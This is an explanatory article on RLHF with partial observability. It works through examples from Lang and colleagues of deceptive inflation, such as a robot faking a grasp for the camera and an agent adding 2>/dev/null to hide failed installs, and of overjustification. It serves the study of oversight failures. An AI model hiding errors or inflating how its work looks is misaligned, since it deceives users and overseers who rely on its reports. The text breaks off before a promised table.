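# When human labelers and reward models see different information

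## What the labeler, the reward model and the policy each see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments, for tasks where nobody can write down a good formula for success. Labelers compare samples of a system's behavior, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system, called the policy, then trains to score well with the reward model. The theory behind RLHF assumes that all three have the same information. Often they do not, and the resulting problems depend on which of them lacks which information.

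*Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI blog post about joint work with DeepMind, describes an early case. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while human evaluators watched through a camera. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The post includes no count of how often this happened, but the mechanism is easy to infer. A flat image carries little information about depth, so a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around a ball. If evaluators approve of both, training reinforces whichever the robot finds first. The robot doesn't need to know that anyone is watching. OpenAI's team addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

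In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) include the hand among about 60 cases of systems that satisfy an objective as written but not as intended. They attribute the hand's behavior to the human feedback itself, and list poor generalization by the reward model as a separate cause.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The policy is the system being trained. It takes in observations and outputs actions or, if it is a chatbot, takes in a prompt and writes an answer. A trajectory is the full record of one episode. In the experiments behind OpenAI's post, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), three processes ran side by side. The policy acted and produced trajectories. A program cut short segments from them and showed them in pairs to a person, the labeler, who picked the better one. The reward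 model trained on the growing set of these choices, and its scores trained the policy.

A reward model makes it possible to train a policy with little human time. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's companion post, reports that a person had to review about 0.1% of the behavior. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took around 900 comparisons and under an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model was the only source of evaluation for nearly all of that experience.

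Turning choices into scores requires a rule that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each item gets a score r, and the probability that the labeler prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings determining the predicted odds that one beats the other. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from the theory of consumer choice. It follows exactly if the labeler perceives each item's score plus a random disturbance, drawn independently from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the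 item with the higher total. The model therefore allows for inconsistent labelers, but it treats their inconsistency as noise unrelated to the situation they are judging.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeler's choice. In the 2017 version, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards predicted for each moment in it. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and a comparison that the labeler could not judge is excluded from the data. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize predicted reward.

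In the recipe that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes for language models, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to preferences between answers, then optimize the first model, the policy, against the reward model. The standard reward model takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns a single number. RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs with a simple cross-entropy loss, so the reward model's inputs are the same as the policy's.

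*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates a theorem for the ideal case, in which the labeler sees the whole trajectory and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule. Unlimited comparisons then determine every trajectory's return, meaning its total true reward, up to one added constant, because each choice probability gives the difference in return between two trajectories. The constant is the same for every trajectory and doesn't affect which policy is best, so the comparisons are enough to determine the best policy.

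### Three channels of information

Outside the ideal case, each party has its own inputs. The labeler sees a video, a transcript or a finished answer, and also draws on outside knowledge. The reward model receives the numbers, pixels or text that its designers give it. The policy receives its own observations during training and deployment.

In the 2017 experiments, the labelers and the reward model already saw different information. Contractors watched pairs of movie clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically answered within three to five seconds. For the simulated robots, the reward model received the observation and action at each time step instead of the clips. The observations included quantities such as positions and velocities, and the actions were the torques that the policy applied at the joints. In the Atari experiments, what the labelers and the reward model saw was more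 similar. The reward model received four consecutive screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, the same input as the policy, and the researchers blacked out the score so that the reward model could not simply read it.

Christiano and colleagues noticed part of the mismatch. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize large torques, and the team removed the penalty because a human supervisor cannot see torques directly, though the torques stayed among the reward model's inputs. Their written instructions covered other things that contractors could not see. Contractors were to judge only what they saw in the clip. In a pendulum-balancing task, the pendulum sometimes slid off the side of the screen. The team told contractors that a visible pendulum still standing beats one they cannot see, and that many other such pairs would be "can't tells." For Atari, a player already dead when the clip began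 counted as average play. These rules are sensible, but they assign a value to things the contractors did not see, and the reward model learns that value.

The table sets out the mismatches that matter most for what the reward model learns.

| Mismatch | Robot example | Chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| The labeler sees less than the reward model and the policy | A hand hovers between the camera and an object, and the evaluator takes it for a grasp | A user rates an answer without seeing the web pages that the chatbot drew on |
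| The reward model lacks something the labeler has | Preferences depend on food staying on a spoon, but the reward model receives no data about the food | Some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the reward model does not receive the criterion |
| The reward model has inputs that the labeler ignored or never saw | Preferences depend mainly on an arm's distance from a target, but the reward model also receives joint angles and speeds | Labelers judge whether an answer is correct, but the reward model also receives its length and formatting |

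The browsing example comes from Lang and colleagues, who also analyze an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages to where the user will not see them. If users assume the installation succeeded when they see no errors, training favors hiding the errors. Lang and colleagues call this kind of behavior deceptive inflation.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran the spoon experiment in simulation, with a program in the labeler's place. When the reward model received data about the food, the resulting policy fed the simulated patient with a success rate of 97.3%. Without those data, the rate fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A third policy, which also had no data about the food but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99.0% of the time,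 so the failures came from the reward model's lack of food data rather than the policy's.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any information that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". It need not be physical, and can include the labeling criterion, the labeler's identity and even the date. The reward model can also lack information about the past. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that two different histories can end in the same observation but have different expected rewards. For example, a robot might shut a drawer with a cup inside or shut an empty one. A reward model that receives only the current camera image has to give both cases the same score.

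The arm in the table's last row also comes from Tien and colleagues. Their robot learned to fold its arm and spin because high joint speeds were slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Lambert mentions length bias in chatbots among the unexpected difficulties of RLHF. That example is less clear than the robot one, since some labelers may like long answers, which would make length part of their judgment.

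An input that the labeler never saw can do two kinds of damage, depending on whether knowing it would have changed the labeler's verdict. For example, an evaluator would change the verdict on learning that the robot's hand was empty, but not on learning the joint speeds of an arm that had reached its target.

### The average label

One principle explains much of what follows from these mismatches: with unlimited data, a flexible reward model learns the average label given its own input. To see why, collect all the comparisons in which the reward model receives exactly the same input, and suppose that labelers chose A in a fraction p of them. If the model gives A a probability q, its average loss on these comparisons is

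−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and this is smallest when q equals p. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts p into a score gap of log(p / (1 − p)). The reason why labelers chose A in that fraction of cases never enters the calculation.

Suppose a chatbot can give a technical answer, A, or a plain one, B. The labeler knows whether the person asking is a specialist or a beginner, and the two are equally common. The labeler picks A 90% of the time for specialists and 20% of the time for beginners, which correspond to score gaps (A's score minus B's) of about 2.20 and −1.39. If the reward model receives the two answers but not who is asking, it learns that A wins 55% of the time overall, which is a score gap of about 0.20.

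A gap of 0.20 implies near indifference, but the labeler has a clear preference in each context. A labeler who mildly preferred A for everybody would produce the same 55%, and the reward model's data can't distinguish the two cases. Optimization makes this worse, because a policy trained to maximize the score gives the technical answer every time, however small the gap. Beginners then get the answer that the labeler rejects in 80% of their cases. Switching answers to suit the person would match the labeler's choice 85% of the time overall, against 55% for always giving A. But even a policy that could tell specialists from beginners would gain no reward by switching, since the reward model scores the answers the same way for both groups.

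Suppose instead that the reward model receives the context and the labeler does not. The labeler considers a specialist and a beginner equally likely and, as Lang and colleagues assume in their model, compares the answers' expected scores. The average gap between the scores, taken over 2.20 and −1.39, is about 0.41, so the labeler chooses A 60% of the time. The reward model learns this same figure for specialists and beginners, because the labels do not vary with the context. (The figure is 60% here and 55% before because this labeler averages scores, whereas the blind reward model averaged choices.) Similarly, a reward model for the robot hand could receive the exact position of every finger and still score hovering as highly as grasping if the evaluators cannot tell them apart.

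The principle can fail when there are many answers. The gap between two scores can reproduce any preference percentage for one pair of answers, but one score per answer usually cannot reproduce the averaged percentages for every pair at once. The learned ranking then follows a voting rule called the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for the case where every pair is equally likely to be compared.

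The condition of unlimited data also matters. If the data are unlimited and cover every combination of inputs, an irrelevant input does no harm, because the average label is the same at every joint speed and the reward model learns to disregard speed. Real data sets are finite and uneven, and training pushes the policy toward high scores in situations that the labels never covered. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. They concluded that labeling has to continue while the policy learns, so that new behavior gets new labels. Continued labeling would not have helped with the robot hand, because the people giving the new labels would have been watching through the same camera.

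## How a labeler's partial view becomes the learned reward

A labeler who cannot see whether a robot's fingers have closed around a ball still has to choose between clips, and so has to guess in part. Lang and colleagues add this guess to the theory of RLHF and keep the other idealized assumptions: a single labeler with fixed preferences compares whole trajectories, comparisons are unlimited, and the policy observes the full state. Because only the labeler's view is partial, they can work out what the reward model learns instead of the true return and how a policy that maximizes it will behave.

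### From the labeler's belief to the learned return

The observation function O maps each state of the environment to what the labeler sees. Applied to a whole trajectory τ, it gives the labeler's view of the episode, O(τ). Two different trajectories can look the same to the labeler, as a real grasp and a hovering hand did on camera.

The labeler's belief, B, assigns a probability to every trajectory τ′ that could lie behind that view. The probabilities must add up to 1, but the main results do not require them to be accurate. The labeler then averages the true return, G, over the possibilities, which gives the observed return:

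G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) × G(τ′), summing over all trajectories τ′.

The labeler has the same preferences as in the ideal case and knows that part of the episode is hidden, but must still give the same score to two trajectories that look identical to them.

The labeler's choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule, applied to the gap between the two options' observed returns. Lang and colleagues multiply that gap by a constant, β, which sets how consistently the labeler picks the option with the higher observed return. Researchers call this Boltzmann-rational choice.

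Standard RLHF ignores O and B and fits a return function to the labeler's choices as if the labeler had seen everything. As in the ideal case, unlimited comparisons determine that function up to an added constant. But the labeler's choices were based on G_obs, so RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, and the reward model's scores are wrong even though it predicts the labeler's choices perfectly.

A policy π has a true value, J(π), which is the average of G over the trajectories it produces, and an observed value, J_obs(π), which is the average of G_obs over the same trajectories. Reinforcement learning on the learned reward maximizes J_obs. Rearranging the sums shows that J_obs is also the average true return of the trajectories that the labeler believes took place. A policy can therefore raise J_obs either by producing good trajectories or by making the labeler believe that good trajectories took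 place. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, leads to the same objective.

### Real and fake grasps

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the robot hand. A real grasp is worth 1. The robot succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a real grasp, and the rest are visible failures worth 0. A fake grasp, with the hand hovering between the camera and the ball, is also worth 0, but it is easier to do and looks right 95% of the time. A labeler who sees a grasp that looks right believes it is real with probability 0.8, so any grasp that looks right has an observed return of 0.8, whether or not it is real.

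Honest grasping therefore has an observed value of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and faking has an observed value of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The true values are 0.6 for honest grasping and 0 for faking, but training produces a robot that fakes every time.

A more suspicious labeler would not change this. If the labeler's belief is q instead of 0.8, the observed values are 0.6q and 0.95q, so faking still wins for any q above zero. Real and fake grasps look the same to the labeler, so doubt lowers their scores equally, and the policy that produces the right look more often still scores higher.

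### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe such failures using two kinds of error. A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's two errors are the averages of these over the trajectories it produces. Its overestimation error minus its underestimation error always equals J_obs − J.

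| Policy | True value J | Observed value J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest grasping | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Faking | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |

Both definitions of failure compare a policy with a reference policy. Lang and colleagues use the policy with the highest true value as the reference. A policy exhibits deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher observed value than the reference. It exhibits overjustification if it reduces the labeler's excessive pessimism, as measured by a lower average underestimation error, but has a lower true value than the reference.

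Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gave childhood examples of deceptive inflation and overjustification in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. In the example of deceptive inflation, a child whose parents want the house clean sweeps the dirt under the couch. In the example of overjustification, the child cleans properly but carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it, which takes longer and interrupts their television.

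"Deceptive" here does not imply intent. Emmons said that he and his coauthors deliberately left the agent's mental processes out of the definition. An agent meets the definition if it finds a misleading behavior by trial and error and repeats it because the behavior scores well, even if the agent has no model of the labeler.

The choice of reference policy affects what counts as deceptive. An agent that stands still leaves people less informed than one that reads them the phone book, but few would call standing still deceptive. Measuring the error in people's estimates of return excludes facts that nobody cares about, and comparing the agent with the best policy means it doesn't have to teach people everything it could. The drawback, which Filan raised, is that the best policy may happen to be very informative, so an ordinary policy could count as deceptive just because it explains less.

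The definitions also overlap. By the numbers in the table, faking counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, even though the robot isn't justifying anything. The average underestimation error falls from 0.12 to 0 because there are no real grasps left to underestimate.

A pure case of overjustification requires that the robot be able to prove its grasp is real. Suppose that after a real grasp it can lift the ball toward the camera, which removes all doubt but wastes time worth 0.1. This policy has a true and an observed value of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A labeler with a belief of 0.8 still values faking most, at 0.76. If the belief drops to 0.5, the labeler values faking at only 0.475 and plain honest grasping at 0.30, so the robot learns to lift the ball after every real grasp. The labeler is never misled, but the robot loses 0.06 of true value compared with plain grasping. Unlike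 in the earlier case, suspicion helps here because the robot can prove its grasp is real.

Emmons described overjustification as a trade-off between getting the task done and keeping people informed, not as a new danger. He accepted that it can be seen as a tax on caution. It also reflects a useful incentive, because a policy that maximizes J_obs gains from showing people good work they would otherwise miss.

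### Why at least one of them must occur

The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes deterministic observations, so each state always looks the same to the labeler. If a policy π* is best by true value but not by observed value, and a policy π_obs is best by observed value but not by true value, then π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation relative to π*, overjustification, or both.

In the proof, π_obs looks better than π* but is actually worse, so J_obs − J must be larger for π_obs than for π*. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so π_obs must have more overestimation than π*, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with the higher observed value is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower true value is overjustification.

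*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) restates the result as an inequality. With a policy's evaluation error defined as J_obs − J, the error for π_obs must exceed the error for π* by at least the true value lost. In the grasping example, the errors are 0.76 and −0.12, a difference of 0.88, and the loss of true value is 0.60. This version makes it clearer that a worse policy can score higher with the labeler only if the labeler's mistakes favor it by enough to offset its lower true value. The inequality does not distinguish hiding failures from giving up true value to advertise successes, which call for different responses.

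Most of the argument is not specific to RLHF. It applies whenever one policy looks better than another but is worse, however someone chooses between them. A manager who tries several finished systems and buys the one that looks best faces the same two risks. The argument involves RLHF only because, under the paper's assumptions, RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs.

### When the labeler is too trusting: hidden errors

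In the paper's examples, an agent installs software for a user, who judges it by the log. In one, the agent can install drivers for a graphics card, worth 1 to the user, and then either stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The attempt succeeds with probability p. Success adds another 10 and failure subtracts 5. The log normally records either outcome, but the agent can add 2>/dev/null to the command to discard error messages. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r.

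If the log confirms the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, there are two explanations. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a return of −4 − r. The labeler gives the hidden failure a probability of p_hide, so the silent log has an observed return of 1 − p_hide(5 + r). A failure that appears in the log has a return of −4. Silence looks better than an admitted failure whenever

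p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

If p is above 1/3, the best policy is to attempt CUDA with normal logging. With a penalty of r = 1, standard RLHF selects that policy only if p_hide, the labeler's probability that a silent log conceals a failure, is above 5/6 (about 83%). Below that threshold, it selects hiding. A penalty of 5 would lower the threshold to 50%.

The following values are for p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5.

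| Policy | True value J | Observed value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Attempt CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding scores 1 higher in observed value but 0.5 lower in true value. The labeler overestimates it by 1.5 on average, so this is deceptive inflation.

If p is below 1/3, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but RLHF never selects that policy, however suspicious the labeler is. An agent that attempts CUDA and hides its errors leaves the same log as one that stopped, except when the attempt succeeds and the log shows a success. Hiding therefore always looks better to the labeler than stopping. With p = 0.1 and a very suspicious labeler (p_hide = 0.9), RLHF selects attempting CUDA with normal logging. Because stopping would look like hiding a failure, the agent makes an attempt that fails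 90% of the time. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value from 1, for stopping, to −2.5.

### When the labeler is too suspicious: verbose logs

In the other example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Default logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as no attempt. A --verbose flag makes success visible but fills the log with output the user doesn't want, which carries a penalty of r. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, the labeler believes with probability p_default that the installation succeeded.

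The paper's formulas imply that a NumPy installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. Leaving out the value of Python, which all three options share, gives these values:

| Option | True value J | Observed value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 5 × p_default |
| Install with default logging | 6p − 1 | 5p × p_default − (1 − p) |
| Install with verbose logging | p(6 − r) − 1 | p(6 − r) − 1 |

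Lang and colleagues consider the case where p is high enough to make default logging the best choice. RLHF never selects it. Skipping NumPy guarantees a silent log, whereas installing it with default logging produces a silent log only if the installation succeeds. Skipping therefore always looks better. What remains is a choice between skipping and verbose logging, and skipping wins when

p_default > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

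With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3. A trusting labeler (p_default = 0.9) gets an agent that skips the work, with an observed value of 4.5 and a true value of 0. A suspicious labeler (p_default = 0.1) gets an agent that produces verbose logs, with a true value of 1.5. The best policy has a true value of 2. With these numbers, too much suspicion loses much less true value than too much trust, but a larger r would narrow the difference.

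### Predicted and measured switching points

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds in simulations where a program replaced the labeler. For the CUDA example, they compared the observed returns of all 28 pairs of trajectories. They then fitted a reward model to the exact choice probabilities over 113,400 training updates and computed the best policy under that model with value iteration, a standard method for small environments. They fixed p at 0.5 and varied the penalty r and the labeler's belief. In the CUDA example, the policy switched between hiding and normal logging exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched the formula except in four cases, where the trained agent used verbose logging although the formula predicted that it would skip the installation.

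The form of the reward model may explain the four exceptions. The model was a list with one reward per state, and a trajectory's return was the sum of the rewards along the way, but the derivation of G_obs assumes that the learned function can give each trajectory any return. A list of state rewards can reproduce G_obs exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example. In the NumPy example, installing Python has to raise the summed return by the same amount whether the agent then stops or visibly fails to install NumPy, while the labeler's optimism about silent logs raises the return only when the agent stops. The fitted rewards are therefore a compromise in which silence is valued less than the labeler values it, which favors verbose logging.

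This means that the structure of a reward model can weaken the incentive to mislead. Emmons similarly told Filan that an agent might learn to reach the good states without the wasteful display if it worked out which states the labeler valued, instead of only ranking whole trajectories. Otherwise, the simulations serve to check the algebra. They involved no human users, so they don't show how suspicious people are when a log shows no output.

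### How labelers really choose

Human labelers do not follow the Boltzmann rule. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of preference learning, describes two departures from it. First, people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different attributes dominate different comparisons, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Second, labelers differ from one another, whereas Lang and colleagues assume a single labeler.

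Evidence also suggests that people judge short segments of behavior more by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones, than by total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Knox and colleagues that differences in regret predicted people's choices between segments better than differences in summed reward. This is less of a problem when people compare whole episodes. If two episodes start in the same state and chance plays no part, the one with less regret also has the higher return.

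The strength of preferences is harder to set aside. Scoring a policy that sometimes produces a good log and sometimes a bad one means weighing the two, so the thresholds above depend on how much better one log is than another. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this from how often labelers choose each option. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that this estimate is unreliable, because two improvements can win equally often but differ greatly in importance, and because real data sets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers. In the paper's experiments, Bradley–Terry scores were poor predictors of the strengths that labelers reported directly. The exact figure of 5/6 is therefore not a reliable prediction about real users, even if the direction of the effect is right.

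*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting β, which developers usually treat as fixed, so that less reliable judgments carry less weight. This might help with bias, but it would not help a labeler watching the robot hand through a single camera, because that labeler may judge the video consistently and without bias.

Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality an optimistic assumption, because it lets RLHF recover the exact strength of every preference from the pattern of the labeler's inconsistencies. They also prove that replacing it with another model of how labelers choose would not be enough to make an honest attempt the agent's best policy. In their counterexample, which closely resembles the robot hand, an agent can fail visibly, fake a success that always looks right, or attempt a real success and sometimes fail visibly. The real success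 is the most valuable, but the labeler cannot tell it from the fake, so the learned reward gives both the same score whatever rule the labeler uses to choose. If that score is higher than the score for visible failure, faking is the best policy. If it is lower, failing on purpose is best. If the scores are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer any of the three.

### Random observations and limited data

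The proof uses the assumption of deterministic observations to show that RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs. Suppose instead that a log is sometimes cut off at random, so that the same trajectory looks 4 points better than a reference trajectory half the time and equal to it the other half. The average gap is 2. With β = 1, the labeler prefers the trajectory 98% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or 74% overall, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a gap of about 1.05. RLHF then fails to recover the average observed return, so it may not select the policy with the highest J_obs. The argument about overestimation and underestimation still holds for any policy with a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best one, but training is no longer guaranteed to find such a policy.

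Assuming unlimited data is also generous. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) examined simulated control tasks in which a planner samples possible plans and gives more weight to those with a high learned reward. In a drawer task with few preference labels, even slight reliance on the learned reward lowered the true return. Slight reliance began to help only at around 1,200 labels. In a plate-sliding task, relying on the learned reward was still harmful with 2,000 labels. Limited data can make a learned reward exploitable regardless of what the labeler sees. More labels can reduce that error, but they bring the learned return closer to G_obs, which still differs from G.

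With limited data, a model might also generalize toward G despite its labels. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) confirms that standard RLHF infers G_obs in this setting, and contrasts it with weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that its own tendencies will lead it toward G. Unlimited comparisons of every pair of trajectories would rule this out, because the labels would then determine the whole learned function.

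The theorem covers policies that fully maximize J_obs. Real training usually stops short of that, and Emmons told Filan that he and his coauthors had not analyzed how training reaches such a policy or what happens if it doesn't.

### A labeler who knows the policy

The labeler in the model doesn't know which policy produced a trajectory, so the labeler's belief stays the same when the policy changes. In the grasping example, a belief of 0.8 is correct for a robot that attempts a real grasp about 86% of the time and fakes the rest. For that robot, J and J_obs are both about 0.52. They diverge when training changes the proportion of real to faked grasps while the labeler's belief stays at 0.8.

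Lang and colleagues prove that the gap disappears for a labeler who knows the exact policy, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. If such a labeler knows that the robot always tries for a real grasp, the labeler's belief that a grasp that looks right is real is 1, and the observed value is 0.6. If the robot always fakes, the belief and the observed value are both 0. If it does each half the time, 77.5% of episodes look right and about 39% of those are real, which gives an observed value of 0.3. All three observed values match the true values. The labeler may still misjudge individual episodes, but the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. This labeler could also calculate the policy's expected return directly, without any observations.

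Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and meeting them for one policy would not be enough. If labelers knew a robot was honest, every grasp that looked right would get a score of 1. A policy trained on those scores would gain by faking, since fakes look right more often. The labelers' belief would have to change along with the policy, but a reward model that gives each trajectory one fixed score can't reflect that change.

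Filan described the difficulty as a search for an equilibrium. A labeler who thinks an agent is 80% likely to deceive will get an agent that overjustifies, and one who thinks it is 1% likely will get an agent that deceives. The labeler's belief is accurate only if it produces the agent it describes. Emmons replied that he and his coauthors had considered letting the labeler choose the belief B strategically to get better behavior.

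Choosing B in this way would require specifying it, which takes only one or two probabilities in the installation examples. Li and colleagues object that beliefs specified by hand don't transfer to the open-ended tasks that language-model agents perform. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people in complex environments form beliefs about a few relevant features rather than complete trajectories. The difficulty of specifying B matters most for methods that try to infer G from a known B. Even when B is known exactly, some ambiguity about G can remain.

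### Good policies that look too good

A labeler can overestimate a policy even when training has selected the best one. Lang and colleagues construct a case with four outcomes, which can be given illustrative values of 10, 6, 2 and 0. The labeler cannot tell 10 from 6, or 2 from 0, and considers the outcomes in each pair equally likely. The agent can aim for any outcome and hits its target, except that aiming for 10 leads to 0 in 60% of cases. Aiming for 10 is therefore worth only 4 on average, and the best policy is to aim for 6. RLHF selects this policy, but the labeler sees an outcome that could be 10 or 6 and scores it as 8, overestimating it by 2. Because the selected policy is the best one, it cannot be more misleading than the best policy, so this is not deceptive inflation.

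RLHF can also select a policy that is better than it looks to the labeler. Suppose four outcomes are worth 10, −100, 5 and 4, and the labeler can't tell 10 from −100, or 5 from 4. Aiming for 4 occasionally leads to −100, while aiming for any other outcome always succeeds. The best policy aims for 10, but the labeler scores it as −45, the average of 10 and −100. RLHF instead selects the policy that aims for 5, which the labeler scores as 4.5. This policy achieves half the value of the best one.

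An agent may also hide things it didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, an episode can start in a bad state by chance. The agent could then collect extra reward, but doing so would reveal the starting state. If that state is bad enough, a policy that maximizes J_obs gives up the extra reward, an avoidable loss, so that the labeler will think the episode may have started somewhere better.

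## What can be recovered when the labeler's view is known

When a labeler approves a fake grasp, standard RLHF counts the approval in favor of faking. An algorithm that accounted for what the labeler saw and believed could count it in favor of real grasping, because that is what the labeler thought had happened. Lang and colleagues study the limits of this correction by giving the algorithm the labeler's exact belief B and unlimited comparisons. Even then, it can recover the true return G in only some environments.

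Standard training predicts the labeler's choices directly from a candidate return function. The belief-aware version changes this step by first working out what a labeler with belief B would expect each view to be worth if the candidate were true, then predicting choices from those expectations. Lang and colleagues call a candidate feedback-compatible if it predicts every choice probability correctly. The true return function always passes this test, so what can be recovered depends on which other functions also pass.

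### What the feedback leaves open

Suppose two outcomes look the same to the labeler, who gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Every choice involving that view then depends on their returns, G1 and G2, only through the sum 0.8 × G1 + 0.2 × G2. If the choices show that this sum is 0.8, relative to a visible outcome worth 0, then returns of (1, 0) fit the feedback, but so do returns of (0, 4). If outcome 1 is a real grasp and outcome 2 is a fake, the robot should grasp under the first pair of returns and fake under the second. More comparisons would measure the sum more precisely, but they would not show which pair is correct.

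Theorem 5.2 of the paper generalizes this. The feedback-compatible functions are exactly those of the form G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ is in both ker B and im Γ.

The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the labeler's beliefs for each possible view. Going from (1, 0) to (0, 4) is one example, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. Γ takes a fixed reward for each state and adds up the rewards along the trajectory. Its image, written im Γ, contains every return function that can be produced this way. Lang and colleagues call the overlap between ker B and im Γ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines G up to a constant, just as it does for a labeler who sees everything.

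If two trajectories always look the same and the labeler considers both possible, some change in ker B raises the return of one and lowers that of the other. Recovery then depends on whether im Γ rules such changes out. It does in the NumPy example, where stopping after Python and silently installing NumPy leave the same log. Suppose the labeler believes with probability 0.9 that a silent log means NumPy is there. The algorithm can find NumPy's value by subtraction:

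1. Trying to install NumPy without Python fails visibly. Comparing this with doing nothing shows that a failure costs 1.
2. Installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy is worth Python's value minus 1. Adding back the 1 gives the value of Python alone, which no log shows for certain.
3. The silent log is worth 4.5 more than that to the labeler. Dividing by 0.9 gives 5, the true value of NumPy.

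The restriction to state rewards, which kept standard RLHF from matching G_obs exactly in this example, is what makes it possible to recover G.

Subtraction doesn't work in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and no other trajectory passes through either success state. The feedback therefore fixes only the average reward for the two kinds of success. Both are worth 10, but if the labeler considers them equally likely, a reward of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors suppressed fits just as well. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, this wrong reward function values suppressing errors at 8 and normal logging at −1.5, although the true values are 3 and 3.5. The labeler judged successful installations correctly, since both kinds are worth the same, but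 never had a reason to compare them, which leaves their individual rewards ambiguous.

This is discouraging for chatbots, whose reward models usually score complete answers instead of adding up rewards for the parts. Without some other restriction on the returns, im Γ then excludes no return function, and the ambiguity is all of ker B. Knowing exactly what the labeler believed would not be enough to determine how much the labeler would value each of two episodes that look alike.

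Random noise can be less damaging than a blocked view. Suppose a blurry camera sometimes makes a real grasp look fake or a fake one look real. A labeler might give the two possibilities probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after one image, and 0.3 and 0.7 after another. The first image is worth 0.8 whether the returns are (1, 0) or (0, 4), but the second is worth 0.3 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the labeler's choices can be used to distinguish the two cases. Lang and colleagues show that if noise is the only obstacle and the labeler reasons by Bayes' rule, the choices can determine G even if the algorithm does not know which noisy view the labeler received. Their conditions rule out noise that erases the differences between trajectories, as a hand blocking the camera would.

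### Testing the correction

Lang and colleagues tested the belief-aware version in the two installation examples, using the same simulated labeler and the same kind of reward model as before. The table gives the policy each method learned, with its true value in parentheses. The penalty r was 1 throughout.

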